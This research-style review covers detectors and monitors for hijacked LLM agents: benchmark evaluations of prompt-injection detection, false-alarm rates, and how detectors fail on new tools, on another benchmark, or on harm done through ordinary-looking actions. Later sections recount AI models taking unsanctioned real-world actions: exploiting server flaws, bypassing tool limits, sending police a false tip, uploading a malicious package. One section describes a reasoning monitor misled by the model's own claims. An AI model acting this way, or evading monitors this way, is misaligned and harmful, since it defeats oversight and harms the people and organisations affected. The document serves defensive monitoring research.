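Metadata seem to work well with a random split, but mostly because the classifier recognises the task. Suppose that one task uses calendar tools and has 8 benign and 8 attacked sessions, while another uses database tools and has 8 benign and 90 attacked sessions. A classifier that rates every database session as more suspicious reaches an AUROC of 0.71, even though it cannot tell attacked sessions from benign ones within either task. What it has learned does not help on a new task with other tools.

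A detector trained only on normal sessions can't learn which tasks attackers chose most often. But a random split would still make its false-positive rate look lower than it would be on new tasks, because the normal test sessions would all come from tasks it saw in training.

The result on new tasks counts against the simplest way to apply a VRAE to agents, which is to model the sequence of tool names with a categorical decoder. The attacks in RAS-Eval mostly change the data passing through the tools rather than the choice of tools, so the model would also need the tools' arguments and responses. Metadata can still help detect other failures. For example, LumiMAS's execution features made it easy to detect agents that followed endless links.

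Embedding the text isn't always enough either. In one run, Zavrak's classifier caught 87% of the attacks that altered both arguments and responses, but only 37% of the 57 that altered arguments alone. Replacing one file path with another changes the embedding very little, and a reconstruction error computed from embeddings would probably miss this change too. A monitor may therefore need to check important values separately, as DeepLog does with the values its parser removes.

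The order of the calls seems to have mattered little. XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.975 on new tasks using only the average and maximum of each embedding component over the session. The best graph network, which had access to the links between calls, reached 0.917. Advani's VAE did poorly on averaged embeddings, where a single bad step could disappear in the average. Keeping the maximum as well may help preserve the signal from such a step, and most attacks in RAS-Eval also leave traces in two places.

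These figures may overstate how useful the content features are. Eight language models produced the benign sessions, while every attack targeted one model, glm-4-flash. Zavrak showed that metadata can't identify this model but could not rule out that the text can, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise glm-4-flash. On ATBench, a collection with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best classifier reached an AUROC of only 0.784.

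### AgentDrift and AgentDojo

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven earlier evaluations, including Zavrak's and those of Trajectory Guard, TrajAD and Skynet. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six did not test on a second benchmark or data source. To find out what such evaluations miss, Abbasi and colleagues used two collections of traces that differ in almost every respect.

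*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) presents the larger one, which has 12,536 synthetic traces of agents handling email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records. Each trace has three to 11 steps. The language model Llama 3.3 70B wrote each one in a single call, including the supposed tool results and a label for every step.

| Type of trace | Number | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
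| Benign | 4,000 | The agent completes an ordinary task |
| Attacked | 5,536 | The agent reads a planted instruction and acts on it |
| Failed attack | 1,500 | The agent reads a planted instruction, rejects it and completes the task |
| Hard negative | 1,500 | Nothing is wrong, but some of the text resembles an attack |

In one attacked trace, a customer asks about a loan. The result of a fee lookup contains a false policy about sending data to an outside address, and the agent registers that address as a payee. In one hard negative, an email asks for a document to be sent to an audit address, but the address belongs to the user's own company. The failed attacks and hard negatives are meant to expose detectors that react to suspicious text without checking what the agent did.

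AgentDojo, the other collection, contains recordings of real agents in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. The agents ran on five OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models from 2024 or early 2025. After removing very short runs, Abbasi and colleagues had 392 benign runs, 2,294 in which the attacker achieved their goal, and 4,987 unsuccessful attacks, which they scored separately. One version of GPT-4o accounts for 81% of the successful attacks.

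They trained five detectors on labelled traces:

- The behavioural classifier is a logistic regression on ten features, such as the number of steps and the variety of tools.
- The combined classifier adds a count of how often the agent called each known tool.
- The recurrent classifier is a GRU that receives the tool names in order, along with the ten features.
- The step-embedding classifier is a small transformer that receives an embedding of each step's tool name, arguments and result.
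- The word classifier is a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in the trace, without regard to their order elsewhere.

The recurrent classifier is the closest to a VRAE's encoder, but it learns to separate two classes and has no decoder. The step-embedding classifier follows the design in *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026). The *DriftNet* version reached an F1 score of 0.983 on AgentDrift tasks that were not in its training data.

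A sixth detector, a prompt released by Meta called AlignmentCheck, needs no training on either collection. At each step, a language model judges whether the agent's latest action still serves the user or some other aim. The model receives the user's request and the names and arguments of all tool calls so far, but not their results. Abbasi and colleagues ran it on Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

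### When two sessions in a hundred are attacks

Abbasi and colleagues set each trained classifier's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. AlignmentCheck flags a session if the model flags any step. Abbasi and colleagues then used the error rates on AgentDrift to calculate what the precision would be if 2% of sessions were attacks.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
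| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural classifier | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 |
| Combined classifier | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Recurrent classifier | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 |
| Word classifier | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.000 | at least 0.771 |
| AlignmentCheck (Llama) | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 |
| AlignmentCheck (Claude) | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 |

If 20 of 1,000 sessions were attacks, the recurrent classifier would raise 58 alarms, of which 14 would be real. The combined classifier would catch 15 attacks but raise 203 alarms. Despite its AUROC of 0.879, an analyst would have to read about 12 false alarms for every real one. For half of the alarms to be real, a detector that catches 80% of attacks could flag at most 1.6% of normal sessions.

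The word classifier meets this requirement easily, but only because of how Llama wrote the traces. For instance, the token "2026" appears in 74% of the benign training traces and 5% of the attacked ones. Pinjari and Saint-Germain had concluded from a weaker baseline that nearly half the attacks could be detected only by modelling the sequence of actions. That baseline caught 8% of the hijacks from which the agent later recovered. The word classifier scores almost perfectly with very little information about order, so their conclusion doesn't hold for detectors that have access to the text.

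Precision also depends on what the normal sessions look like. The combined classifier flagged 12% of the benign traces and 39% of the hard negatives. At a base rate of 2%, its precision would be 0.117 if all normal sessions were like the benign traces and 0.039 if all were like the hard negatives. AgentDrift's designers chose its share of hard negatives, and no one knows what that share would be for a real company's agents.

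The same calculation applies to the LSTM autoencoders that Solomon and colleagues trained on benign runs. Their combined detector had an average recall of 0.768 and a false-positive rate of 0.267. At a base rate of 2%, its precision is

(0.768 × 0.02) / (0.768 × 0.02 + 0.267 × 0.98) ≈ 0.055

or about 17 false alarms for every true one. The table compares it with two of the classifiers at other base rates.

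| Share of sessions with an attack or failure | Combined classifier | Recurrent classifier | LumiMAS, combined detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 2% | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.003 |

The figure of 0.055 is a little unfair to LumiMAS, because tuning the threshold on logs half of which contain failures tends to produce a lenient threshold. An operator who expects few failures would choose a stricter one and accept lower recall. The average over all kinds of failure also hides large differences. For the endless links, the combined detector's precision at a 2% base rate would be about 0.24. If a language model reviews the alarms and dismisses some, as LumiMAS allows, the average would rise to about 0.12.

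### New tools

Agents often gain new tools, so Abbasi and colleagues measured how a detector performs on tools that were absent from its training data. They hid a growing share of the tool names in the AgentDrift test traces and left everything else unchanged.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
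| Behavioural classifier | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
| Combined classifier | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.192 | 0.657 |
| Recurrent classifier | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.045 | 0.737 |

Hiding the tool names completely reverses the ranking of the three detectors. The behavioural classifier is unaffected because it doesn't use tool names. The combined classifier loses its lead over the behavioural one once about half of the tool calls involve unknown tools. The recurrent classifier, the best of the three on familiar tools, ends up flagging almost three-quarters of the harmless traces.

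Both failures come from inputs that the detectors rarely or never received in training. The recurrent classifier represents every unknown tool by the same placeholder. All tools in the training data were known, so the network never learned how to interpret the placeholder. Its output for a sequence of placeholders is therefore essentially arbitrary, and in this case it was mostly "suspicious".

In the combined classifier, calls to known tools lower the suspicion score on balance. When all tools from one domain are new, traces without any known tools miss this reduction, which raises their scores by 1.65 to 1.90 in log-odds. This multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by between five and seven, even for harmless traces. The shift is the same for all these traces, so it doesn't change their order relative to each other, but it pushes many harmless ones over the threshold.

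Abbasi and colleagues largely fixed the problem with dropout, which hides part of the input at random during training. For the recurrent classifier, they replaced each tool name with the placeholder 20% of the time, so the network learned to judge traces with some names missing. With all test names hidden, dropout raised its AUROC from 0.674 to 0.794, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7% however many names were hidden. Dropout did not lower the AUROC on familiar tools, which was 0.943.

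But dropout can't supply information about a new tool. In a harder test, the researchers trained on four of the five domains and tested on the fifth, whose tools were all new. The recurrent classifier's AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.74 without dropout and between 0.75 and 0.87 with it. Even with dropout, it scored slightly below the behavioural classifier in every domain, so the sequence of tool names no longer gave it an advantage.

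The step-embedding classifier avoids the placeholder because it can embed a new tool's name as text. It still ranked attacked traces well in the unfamiliar domains, with AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.96, but its threshold no longer fitted. The false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three domains, and recall fell to 62% and 35% in the other two.

An operator can reset a threshold without labels by choosing the value that flags a certain share of recent sessions. When Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 sessions from the new domain, the combined classifier still flagged between 22% and 31% of the harmless traces on average. At a 2% attack rate, the recurrent classifier's recall fell below 28%. Resetting the threshold controls the number of alarms but doesn't improve how the classifier ranks sessions.

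Having no familiar tools is an extreme case, and it arises partly because AgentDrift's domains share no tools. A similar test on AgentDojo left out one environment at a time, and the combined classifier did not consistently do worse than the behavioural one. New tasks with familiar tools also caused little trouble on AgentDrift. All tasks in an AgentDrift domain draw on the same set of tools, so tool names don't identify the task as they do in RAS-Eval.

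### From one benchmark to another

The largest failure came when Abbasi and colleagues trained the detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo.

| Detector | Trained on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDojo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural classifier | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined classifier | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Recurrent classifier | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step-embedding classifier | 0.481 | 0.956 |
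| Word classifier | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck (Llama) | 0.930 without training | |
| AlignmentCheck (Claude) | 0.934 without training | |

The figures are AUROCs on AgentDojo. Every detector trained on AgentDrift performed at about chance. The combined classifier, for example, flagged 22.4% of the benign runs and 22.5% of the hijacked ones. The same designs did much better after training on other AgentDojo tasks (last column), so AgentDojo itself isn't unusually hard.

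The text of the two benchmarks explains much of this. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases used by the attackers appear in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and none of the benign ones, so searching for them separates the two with an AUROC of 0.998. The phrases also appear in 95% of the unsuccessful attacks, so the search detects attempted attacks but hardly shows whether they succeeded. A classifier trained on AgentDojo can learn these phrases, and one trained on AgentDrift can learn Llama's writing habits, but neither cue helps much on the other benchmark. Also, only seven of AgentDojo's 67 tools appear in AgentDrift.

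Differences in wording may not have caused the whole failure, because the two collections also differ in their tasks, attacks and definitions of a hijack. Abbasi and colleagues also tested only one pair of benchmarks, in one direction. Attackers can influence some of the features these detectors use, so the detectors could perform even worse against an attacker who adapts to them.

AlignmentCheck probably did well because it compares each action with the user's request, which doesn't depend on the wording of a particular benchmark's attacks. Trajectory Guard similarly matches plans to tasks. However, Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo before releasing it and may have refined it for that benchmark, so 0.930 could be somewhat inflated.

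Even this monitor would raise too many false alarms. With Llama, it flagged 90% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs but also 17% of the benign ones. At a 2% base rate, its precision would be 0.096. With Claude, it flagged 88% of the hijacked runs and 4% of the benign ones, which raises the precision to 0.32. But on AgentDrift, the Claude version flagged 31% of the normal traces, and its precision would be 0.054. An operator could not have predicted this drop from the AgentDojo result alone.

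### Detectors that learn only from normal runs

A VRAE trained on normal traces would avoid some of these problems. It needs no labelled attacks for training, so it can't learn the phrases that one group of attackers happened to use, and its operator doesn't have to rely on attacks from a public benchmark resembling future ones. The operator can train the model on recordings of the agents it will monitor, so transfer from AgentDrift to AgentDojo matters much less.

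New tools, however, are likely to cause more trouble for such a model than for a classifier. An unknown tool leaves a classifier with less information, but dropout can train it to rely on the rest of the trace. A detector of unusual data treats the same tool as evidence of an anomaly. For example, LumiMAS's autoencoders flagged 89% of benign runs after the trip planner gained a weather tool.

Dropout would reduce false alarms about new tools, but it would also make the monitor less sensitive when a hijacked agent calls a tool it has never used before. Suppose a categorical decoder gives unknown tools a probability of 0.0001, so each call to one adds 9.2 to the negative log-probability, while a familiar call with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1. If a fifth of the tool names in the training traces are randomly replaced with the placeholder for unknown tools, the model will learn to give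 that placeholder a probability of about 0.2, and a call to an unknown tool will add only 1.6.

New tasks raise the same difficulty. Failed attacks could also cause problems for a detector that scores embedded text, because a planted instruction is unusual text even if the agent ignores it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary runs cannot learn that failed attacks are harmless, as a classifier can from labelled examples.

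Zavrak first trained a network to represent benign sessions without labels, then fine-tuned it on labelled attacks. With all the labels, it scored no better than a network trained from scratch (0.939 against 0.944), and with 5% of them it scored considerably worse (0.556 against 0.707). Using metadata alone, it scored 0.510. This is weak evidence about a VRAE, since the network did not reconstruct its input and the final detector still used labels.

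Zhang and colleagues obtained much better results with Skynet, which uses only benign runs to train and to set its threshold. It represents each run as a graph of steps and dependencies, converts the graph into a vector and measures the distance to the nearest of 150 clusters of normal runs. The table compares Skynet with other detectors trained on normal data, each evaluated on its own test.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
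| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LumiMAS, combined detector | 0.768 | 0.267 | 0.055 |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Graph autoencoder tested by Zhang and colleagues | 0.869 | 0.021 | 0.45 |
| Skynet | 0.894 | 0.009 | 0.67 |

Skynet would meet the requirement that at least half its alarms be real, and it shows that training without attacks doesn't necessarily produce many false alarms. But the false-positive rate is based on only five flagged runs out of 562, so the precision could plausibly be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.86. More importantly, the normal test runs came from the same three simulated environments as the training runs. They included no new tools or kinds of task, the changes that caused the trouble in Abbasi and colleagues' experiments. As with the graph autoencoder, the anomalies came from different collections than the normal runs.

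Recall also fell for attacks that resemble normal work. Skynet caught all 25 cases in which a tool itself was malicious, but only 74% of the 77 indirect prompt injections. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Skynet's many clusters with a single reference point, recall fell from 95% to 66% in a separate set of runs. A VRAE with a standard normal prior also has a single centre, so it might have similar difficulty with agents that do several different kinds of work. Its decoder could partly compensate, but nobody has tested this.

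### TRACE and the effect of the test mix

*TRACE* (Johns, 2026) also tests learning from benign data, but on activity from ordinary computers and networked devices rather than language-model agents. Each example is a graph of activity, such as which processes opened which files. A network learns to represent benign graphs, and a new graph's anomaly score is the average distance from its representation to the five nearest from training. Johns compared this method with GraphCL, also trained on benign graphs, and with a network trained on labelled attacks. The table gives F1 scores.

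| Dataset | TRACE | GraphCL | Trained on labelled attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StreamSpot (computer activity) | 0.923 | 0.450 | 0.963 |
| GraSec-IoT (networked devices) | 0.790 | 0.975 | 0.994 |
| Unicorn Wget (computer activity) | 0.583 | 0.203 | 0.367 |

Johns concludes that the method helps on some datasets and not on others. These scores may not support even that conclusion, because the detectors were tested on different data. For StreamSpot, the reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that about half of TRACE's test graphs were attacks, compared with about a sixth for the other two methods. This difference puts the other two methods' F1 scores at a disadvantage.

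On GraSec-IoT, more than 90% of the graphs used to test the other two methods appear to have been attacks, so flagging every graph would have given an F1 score of about 0.96. GraphCL's lead over TRACE there is therefore weak evidence of which detector is better. On Unicorn Wget, flagging every graph in a balanced test would give an F1 score of 0.667, higher than TRACE's.

The precision of TRACE's best result would also be lower if attacks were rare. A precision of 0.862 and a recall of 0.996 on a balanced test imply a false-positive rate of about 16%. If only 2% of cases were attacks, the precision would be 0.11. Johns also chose the threshold using validation graphs that included labelled attacks.

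Johns expects legitimate but unfamiliar changes to cause false alarms, although the experiments don't measure this. Adding recent activity to the set of normal examples would reduce these false alarms, but if nobody checks that activity first, the detector could end up treating an undetected attack as normal.

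## Monitoring agents in use: Google's system and the problem of defining normal

A company that runs its own agents has logs of their sessions, but nobody has read most of them, and it has no benchmark labels showing which sessions were normal. It must decide what to compare each new session with. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection is a commercial monitor that attempts this for customers' agents. In September 2026 it was in private preview, so customers had to apply to try it.

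### Three layers of analysis

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a monitor for agents that run on Google's platform and record their activity through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software logs and traces. The monitor uses these records, which cover tool calls and the flow of execution and must include the text of prompts and responses. It therefore has the content that Zavrak's metadata-only classifier lacked.

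The first layer applies statistics and small machine-learning models to all the traffic and picks out unusual sessions. A language model then reads those sessions in depth, decides whether each one is a threat and explains why (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*). The last layer examines individual tool calls, along with their parameters and what happened earlier in the session. Google doesn't specify what kind of model does this.

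Google also does not name the models in the statistical layer. They could include an autoencoder, but nothing in the overview suggests one, so the system is not evidence for or against the VRAE. The overview gives no recall, false-positive rate or precision for any layer, so the system's performance cannot be compared with that of the detectors in the agent experiments.

The monitor works asynchronously, on logs that the agent has already written. This avoids slowing the agent down, but alarms come after the action. Google describes the analysis as near real time but gives no figure in seconds. Each finding has a severity level, a plain-language explanation and recommended actions, and it appears in the console where the customer's security team handles its other alerts.

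The built-in detectors cover tool misuse, abuse of privileges, failures that spread through a workflow, agents that abandon their assigned role, and excessive use of computing resources. Simple counts should catch some of these problems, such as endless loops and runaway token use. Detecting others requires knowing what the agent was supposed to do.

Pogorelec gives an example that falls between the two. A user asks an inventory agent to list 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the same tool until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The calls cause no errors and break no explicit rule. If the catalogue has 10,000 items, the agent makes 100 calls, which any monitor that counts calls would flag if two or three are usual. But the number of calls would be the same whether the user was doing a stocktake or copying the catalogue for a competitor.

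Google is working on a way for customers to define anomalies for their own business by combining plain-language descriptions with fixed rules and testing both on past traffic. A separate Google service detects known attacks. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists malicious programs, escapes from the agent's container and reverse shells, which give an outsider command of the machine. These are bad whatever the agent normally does, so detecting them requires no baseline.

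### How well companies know what is normal

Many security professionals doubt that their organisations have a good baseline for their AI agents. In a survey for a 2026 report by Abnormal AI, nearly half called their organisations not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for normal agent behaviour, while about two in five called them very or extremely effective (Pogorelec, 2026, *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*). Abnormal AI sells behavioural monitoring, so it has an interest in the results.

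That leaves little more than a tenth of respondents in the middle, which is odd for a question about skill. Perhaps the confident respondents run a few agents with narrow jobs and the others run general assistants, or perhaps the two groups understood "effective" differently. Their answers are opinions, and nobody checked them against how many bad sessions the organisations caught.

Other answers in the survey are also hard to reconcile. About 76% of respondents said their organisations keep baselines for user sign-ins, but only about half said so for AI agents. Yet about 72% considered their organisations better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human accounts than from people. Non-human accounts include those that only run scheduled backups, whose normal behaviour is easy to describe, so respondents may have been thinking mainly of such accounts rather than agents.

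An agent can choose steps that nobody specified and use systems that the person who assigned the task never touches. To assess an agent's session, a security team may need to know what the agent was asked to do and whose permissions it had. In the survey, one software company's security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The team may see the network traffic from such an agent but be unable to tell which agent produced it.

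### Unusual but harmless, harmful but usual

Security researchers faced the same problem long before there were AI agents. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why few organisations used machine learning to detect network intrusions despite years of research. Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding things unlike them. Normal network traffic also varies enormously, and analysts must spend time investigating every false alarm, whereas a bad book recommendation does a shop almost no harm.

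Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between detecting that some activity differs from the baseline and knowing whether it is an attack, which is what an operator needs. They recommended choosing a narrow, well-understood threat and then working out why the detector flags what it does. Their argument applies to agents almost unchanged, except that a language model can now do some of the analyst's reading.

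A harmless task can raise an alarm just because it is new. Suppose an accounting agent matches invoices with payments all year and prepares a tax return every December, using tools it hasn't needed for twelve months. Exabeam, another security company, lists the first use of a tool among the agent anomalies its product can detect. Such a rule would flag the agent's first tax return, and a VRAE trained on the invoice work probably would too. The session does differ from the training data, but the alarm is of no use to the company.

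Giving the detector the task as an extra input would help only if the training data contained similar tasks. WADE's developers can list a program's functions, but nobody can list in advance all the tasks that users might give an agent.

The opposite case is harm done through ordinary-looking actions. Suppose a payroll department's agent updates bank details 40 times a month when employees write in. One month a fraudster writes in under an employee's name, and the agent updates that employee's details too. It uses the usual tools in the usual order, and the text has its usual form. Only the account number differs, as it does in every update. No threshold on an anomaly score separates this session from the other 40, so the remedy is a rule, such as having someone phone the employee before the change takes effect.

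### When the baseline itself is wrong

The baseline accurately describes the agent's proper behaviour in both of those cases, but in others it may not, because the logs can already contain misbehaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an extreme example. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

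If somebody trained a detector on all 43 runs without reading them, about a fifth of the runs it learned to treat as normal would contain misbehaviour. A detector that fitted these data well would give misbehaviour a probability of 0.21, or a negative log-probability of 1.6, compared with 9.2 for something that happens once in 10,000 runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, so 21% is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in everyday use. But the runs show that an operator can't assume misbehaviour is rare in a set of logs just because nobody has reported any.

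Even much lower rates of misconduct can set the threshold too high. Suppose 20 of 1,000 held-back runs contain the same misconduct, and the detector correctly scores them above all the others. If the operator sets the threshold so that ten runs exceed it, half of the misconduct goes unflagged. The operator could first have a language model check the training logs for misconduct, but any it misses becomes part of the baseline.

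Normal behaviour also changes over time, and an update to the underlying model can shift it gradually or suddenly. LumiMAS needed retraining after a single new tool was added, and the many false alarms made that obvious. Slow drift is harder to notice. Suppose an agent looks up 20 customer records in an average session, with a standard deviation of 4, and the detector flags any session more than three standard deviations above the average, which is any session with more than 32 lookups. After an update the agent can handle larger jobs, and as users discover this, the average rises by two records a week.

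If the company never changes the baseline, the detector flags half of all sessions after six weeks. If it refits the baseline every week to the week before, much as Alcarria and colleagues did every month for spacecraft, the threshold stays 2.5 standard deviations above the current average, and only about 0.6% of sessions set off an alarm. After 20 weeks the agent looks up 60 records per session, three times as many as at the start, but no single week has looked unusual. Comparing each week with a fixed baseline from before the update would reveal the change, but someone would still have to decide whether 60 records is acceptable.

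An improvement can look like an anomaly too. After several incidents in which its models attacked real systems, Anthropic built a simulated version of one of them. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of the runs, and the later Claude Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. A density model fitted to Mythos 5's choices would give the harmful action an anomaly score of 0.22 (−log 0.8) and the alternative 1.61 (−log 0.2). After the switch to Mythos 5.1, the average score would rise from 0.50 to 1.19 because the new model behaves better.

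### What Anthropic found in its own logs

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes actions that the company's models took on real websites and servers. Some models exploited basic software flaws to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Others used link-shortening services to get around limits in their web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

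Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the best-known case. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form without a name. The police system classed the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

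The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found it in its own test logs. Bot Mutiny's account gives the date but not the method. The police heard about it on 7 or 8 October, depending on the source, and called the delay unacceptable.

No one appears to have published anomaly scores for these runs, so it is unknown whether a VRAE or any similar detector would have flagged them. The police tip looks difficult to detect, because opening a page, filling in a form and submitting it is an ordinary sequence for a model that performs tasks on web pages. The pages were random, so the training data would cover almost every subject, and one more unfamiliar subject wouldn't stand out much. An agent that normally fills in delivery forms would be easier to monitor,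 because a murder inquiry would be far from anything in its logs. An LLM judge would have had a much simpler task if someone had thought to ask it whether the agent had made a false statement to an authority.

Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department form, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026). Counting repeated actions might have caught this if one agent filed all 20 in a single session, but if they came from 20 separate runs, each run could have looked normal.

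The server cases may have been easier to detect. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's tool that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that returned any file on request, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and used the flaw to run commands. That is unusual for this task, but an agent that writes software runs commands all day, and much of what was unusual was in the arguments, which embeddings capture poorly. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 read the settings file of a local government's property map, found access tokens in it and used them to query the server directly. Those requests were normal except for the source of the tokens.

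Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the described cases in a test. Because it already knew the cases, the test is little evidence of how well the tools would block new ones, and Bot Mutiny mentions no false-positive rate. The company also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### A cheap score as a first filter

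An operator can use an anomaly score, as Google uses its statistical layer, to choose which sessions a more expensive reviewer should read. The score then doesn't have to establish whether a session is harmful. Anthropic's search for earlier incidents shows why an operator might need such a filter. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, Fortune (2026) reports. These involved six runs, about one in 23,500. The review missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and a fourth incident turned up among them in August.

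Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, reduced these to 9.2 million, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The two stages found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. The GPT-4o judge in the LumiMAS experiments took 8.4 seconds per log. At that speed, reading all 481 million transcripts one after another would take 128 years, and reading 9.2 million would take about two and a half. Anthropic gives no actual times or costs, and its transcripts are probably much longer than LumiMAS's logs, but the scan cuts the number of transcripts to review by a factor of about 52 regardless of the judge's speed.

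This supports staging in general more than it supports anomaly scores. Anthropic's filter looked for something that had to be present, since a model can't attack a system on the internet without contacting it. A VRAE can miss harmful sessions because they don't have to be unusual.

If the filter catches a share r₁ of the bad sessions and the judge catches a share r₂ of those it receives, together they catch r₁ × r₂. The average time per session is c₁ + f × c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the times the filter and the judge take per session, and f is the share of sessions passed on. Suppose 100 of 100,000 sessions are bad. The filter catches 70% of them and flags 5% of the normal ones. The judge catches 80% of the bad sessions it receives and wrongly flags 4% of the normal ones, and its errors are independent of the filter's. The times below use LumiMAS's 0.057 seconds for the filter and 8.4 seconds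 for the judge.

| Method | Sessions judged | Bad sessions caught | False alarms | Processing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter only | 0 | 70 | 4,995 | 1.6 hours |
| Judge only | 100,000 | 80 | 3,996 | 233 hours |
| Filter, then judge | 5,065 | 56 | 200 | 13 hours |

Staging cuts processing time by about 94% compared with judging every session, and it leaves a person with 256 alarms to read instead of more than 4,000. However, it misses 24 bad sessions that the judge alone would have caught. The independence assumption is also optimistic, because the judge may well flag the same harmless sessions as the filter. In LumiMAS, where a language model reviewed the alarms, false positives fell by about two-thirds, compared with the 96% assumed here.

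Another possible advantage of a score that takes little compute is that the agent's stated reasoning can't influence it. In the most serious of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access. It did have access, and it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, and it failed to flag this incident because it treated the model's repeated claim that its surroundings were simulated as true. A score computed only from tool calls would not have included that claim as input.

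The calls themselves were odd. Before publishing the package at around action 1,400, the model spent hundreds of actions trying email providers, looking for a phone number and searching for money. Anthropic notes that a search for cryptocurrency is unlikely to be part of such an exercise. A detector trained on ordinary exercises might have raised an alarm by action 300. The runs in these incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, and this one had 1,881 actions, so at an even pace a reviewer would have had more than five hours to step in before the model published the package. A judge that read the model's reasoning could still have dismissed the alarm, which is a reason to show the judge only the actions.

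The harm from the police tip consisted of one form submission, so a monitor that reads the log afterwards could only report it. A monitor has to check such actions before they happen. Anthropic now has monitors that block actions live, and in its tests they reliably caught the behaviour seen in the hacking incidents. A filter that takes a few hundredths of a second could run before every action, but the evidence from agents so far suggests it would interrupt a lot of harmless work if it could block actions by itself.

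An operator who uses a filter needs a way to find out what it misses. According to Google's overview, the statistical layer "down-samples" baseline traffic, which may mean that some ordinary sessions also reach the language model. Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions is sensible, but the sample has to be large. In the example above, 30 bad sessions remain among 94,935 unflagged ones, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 73% of the time.
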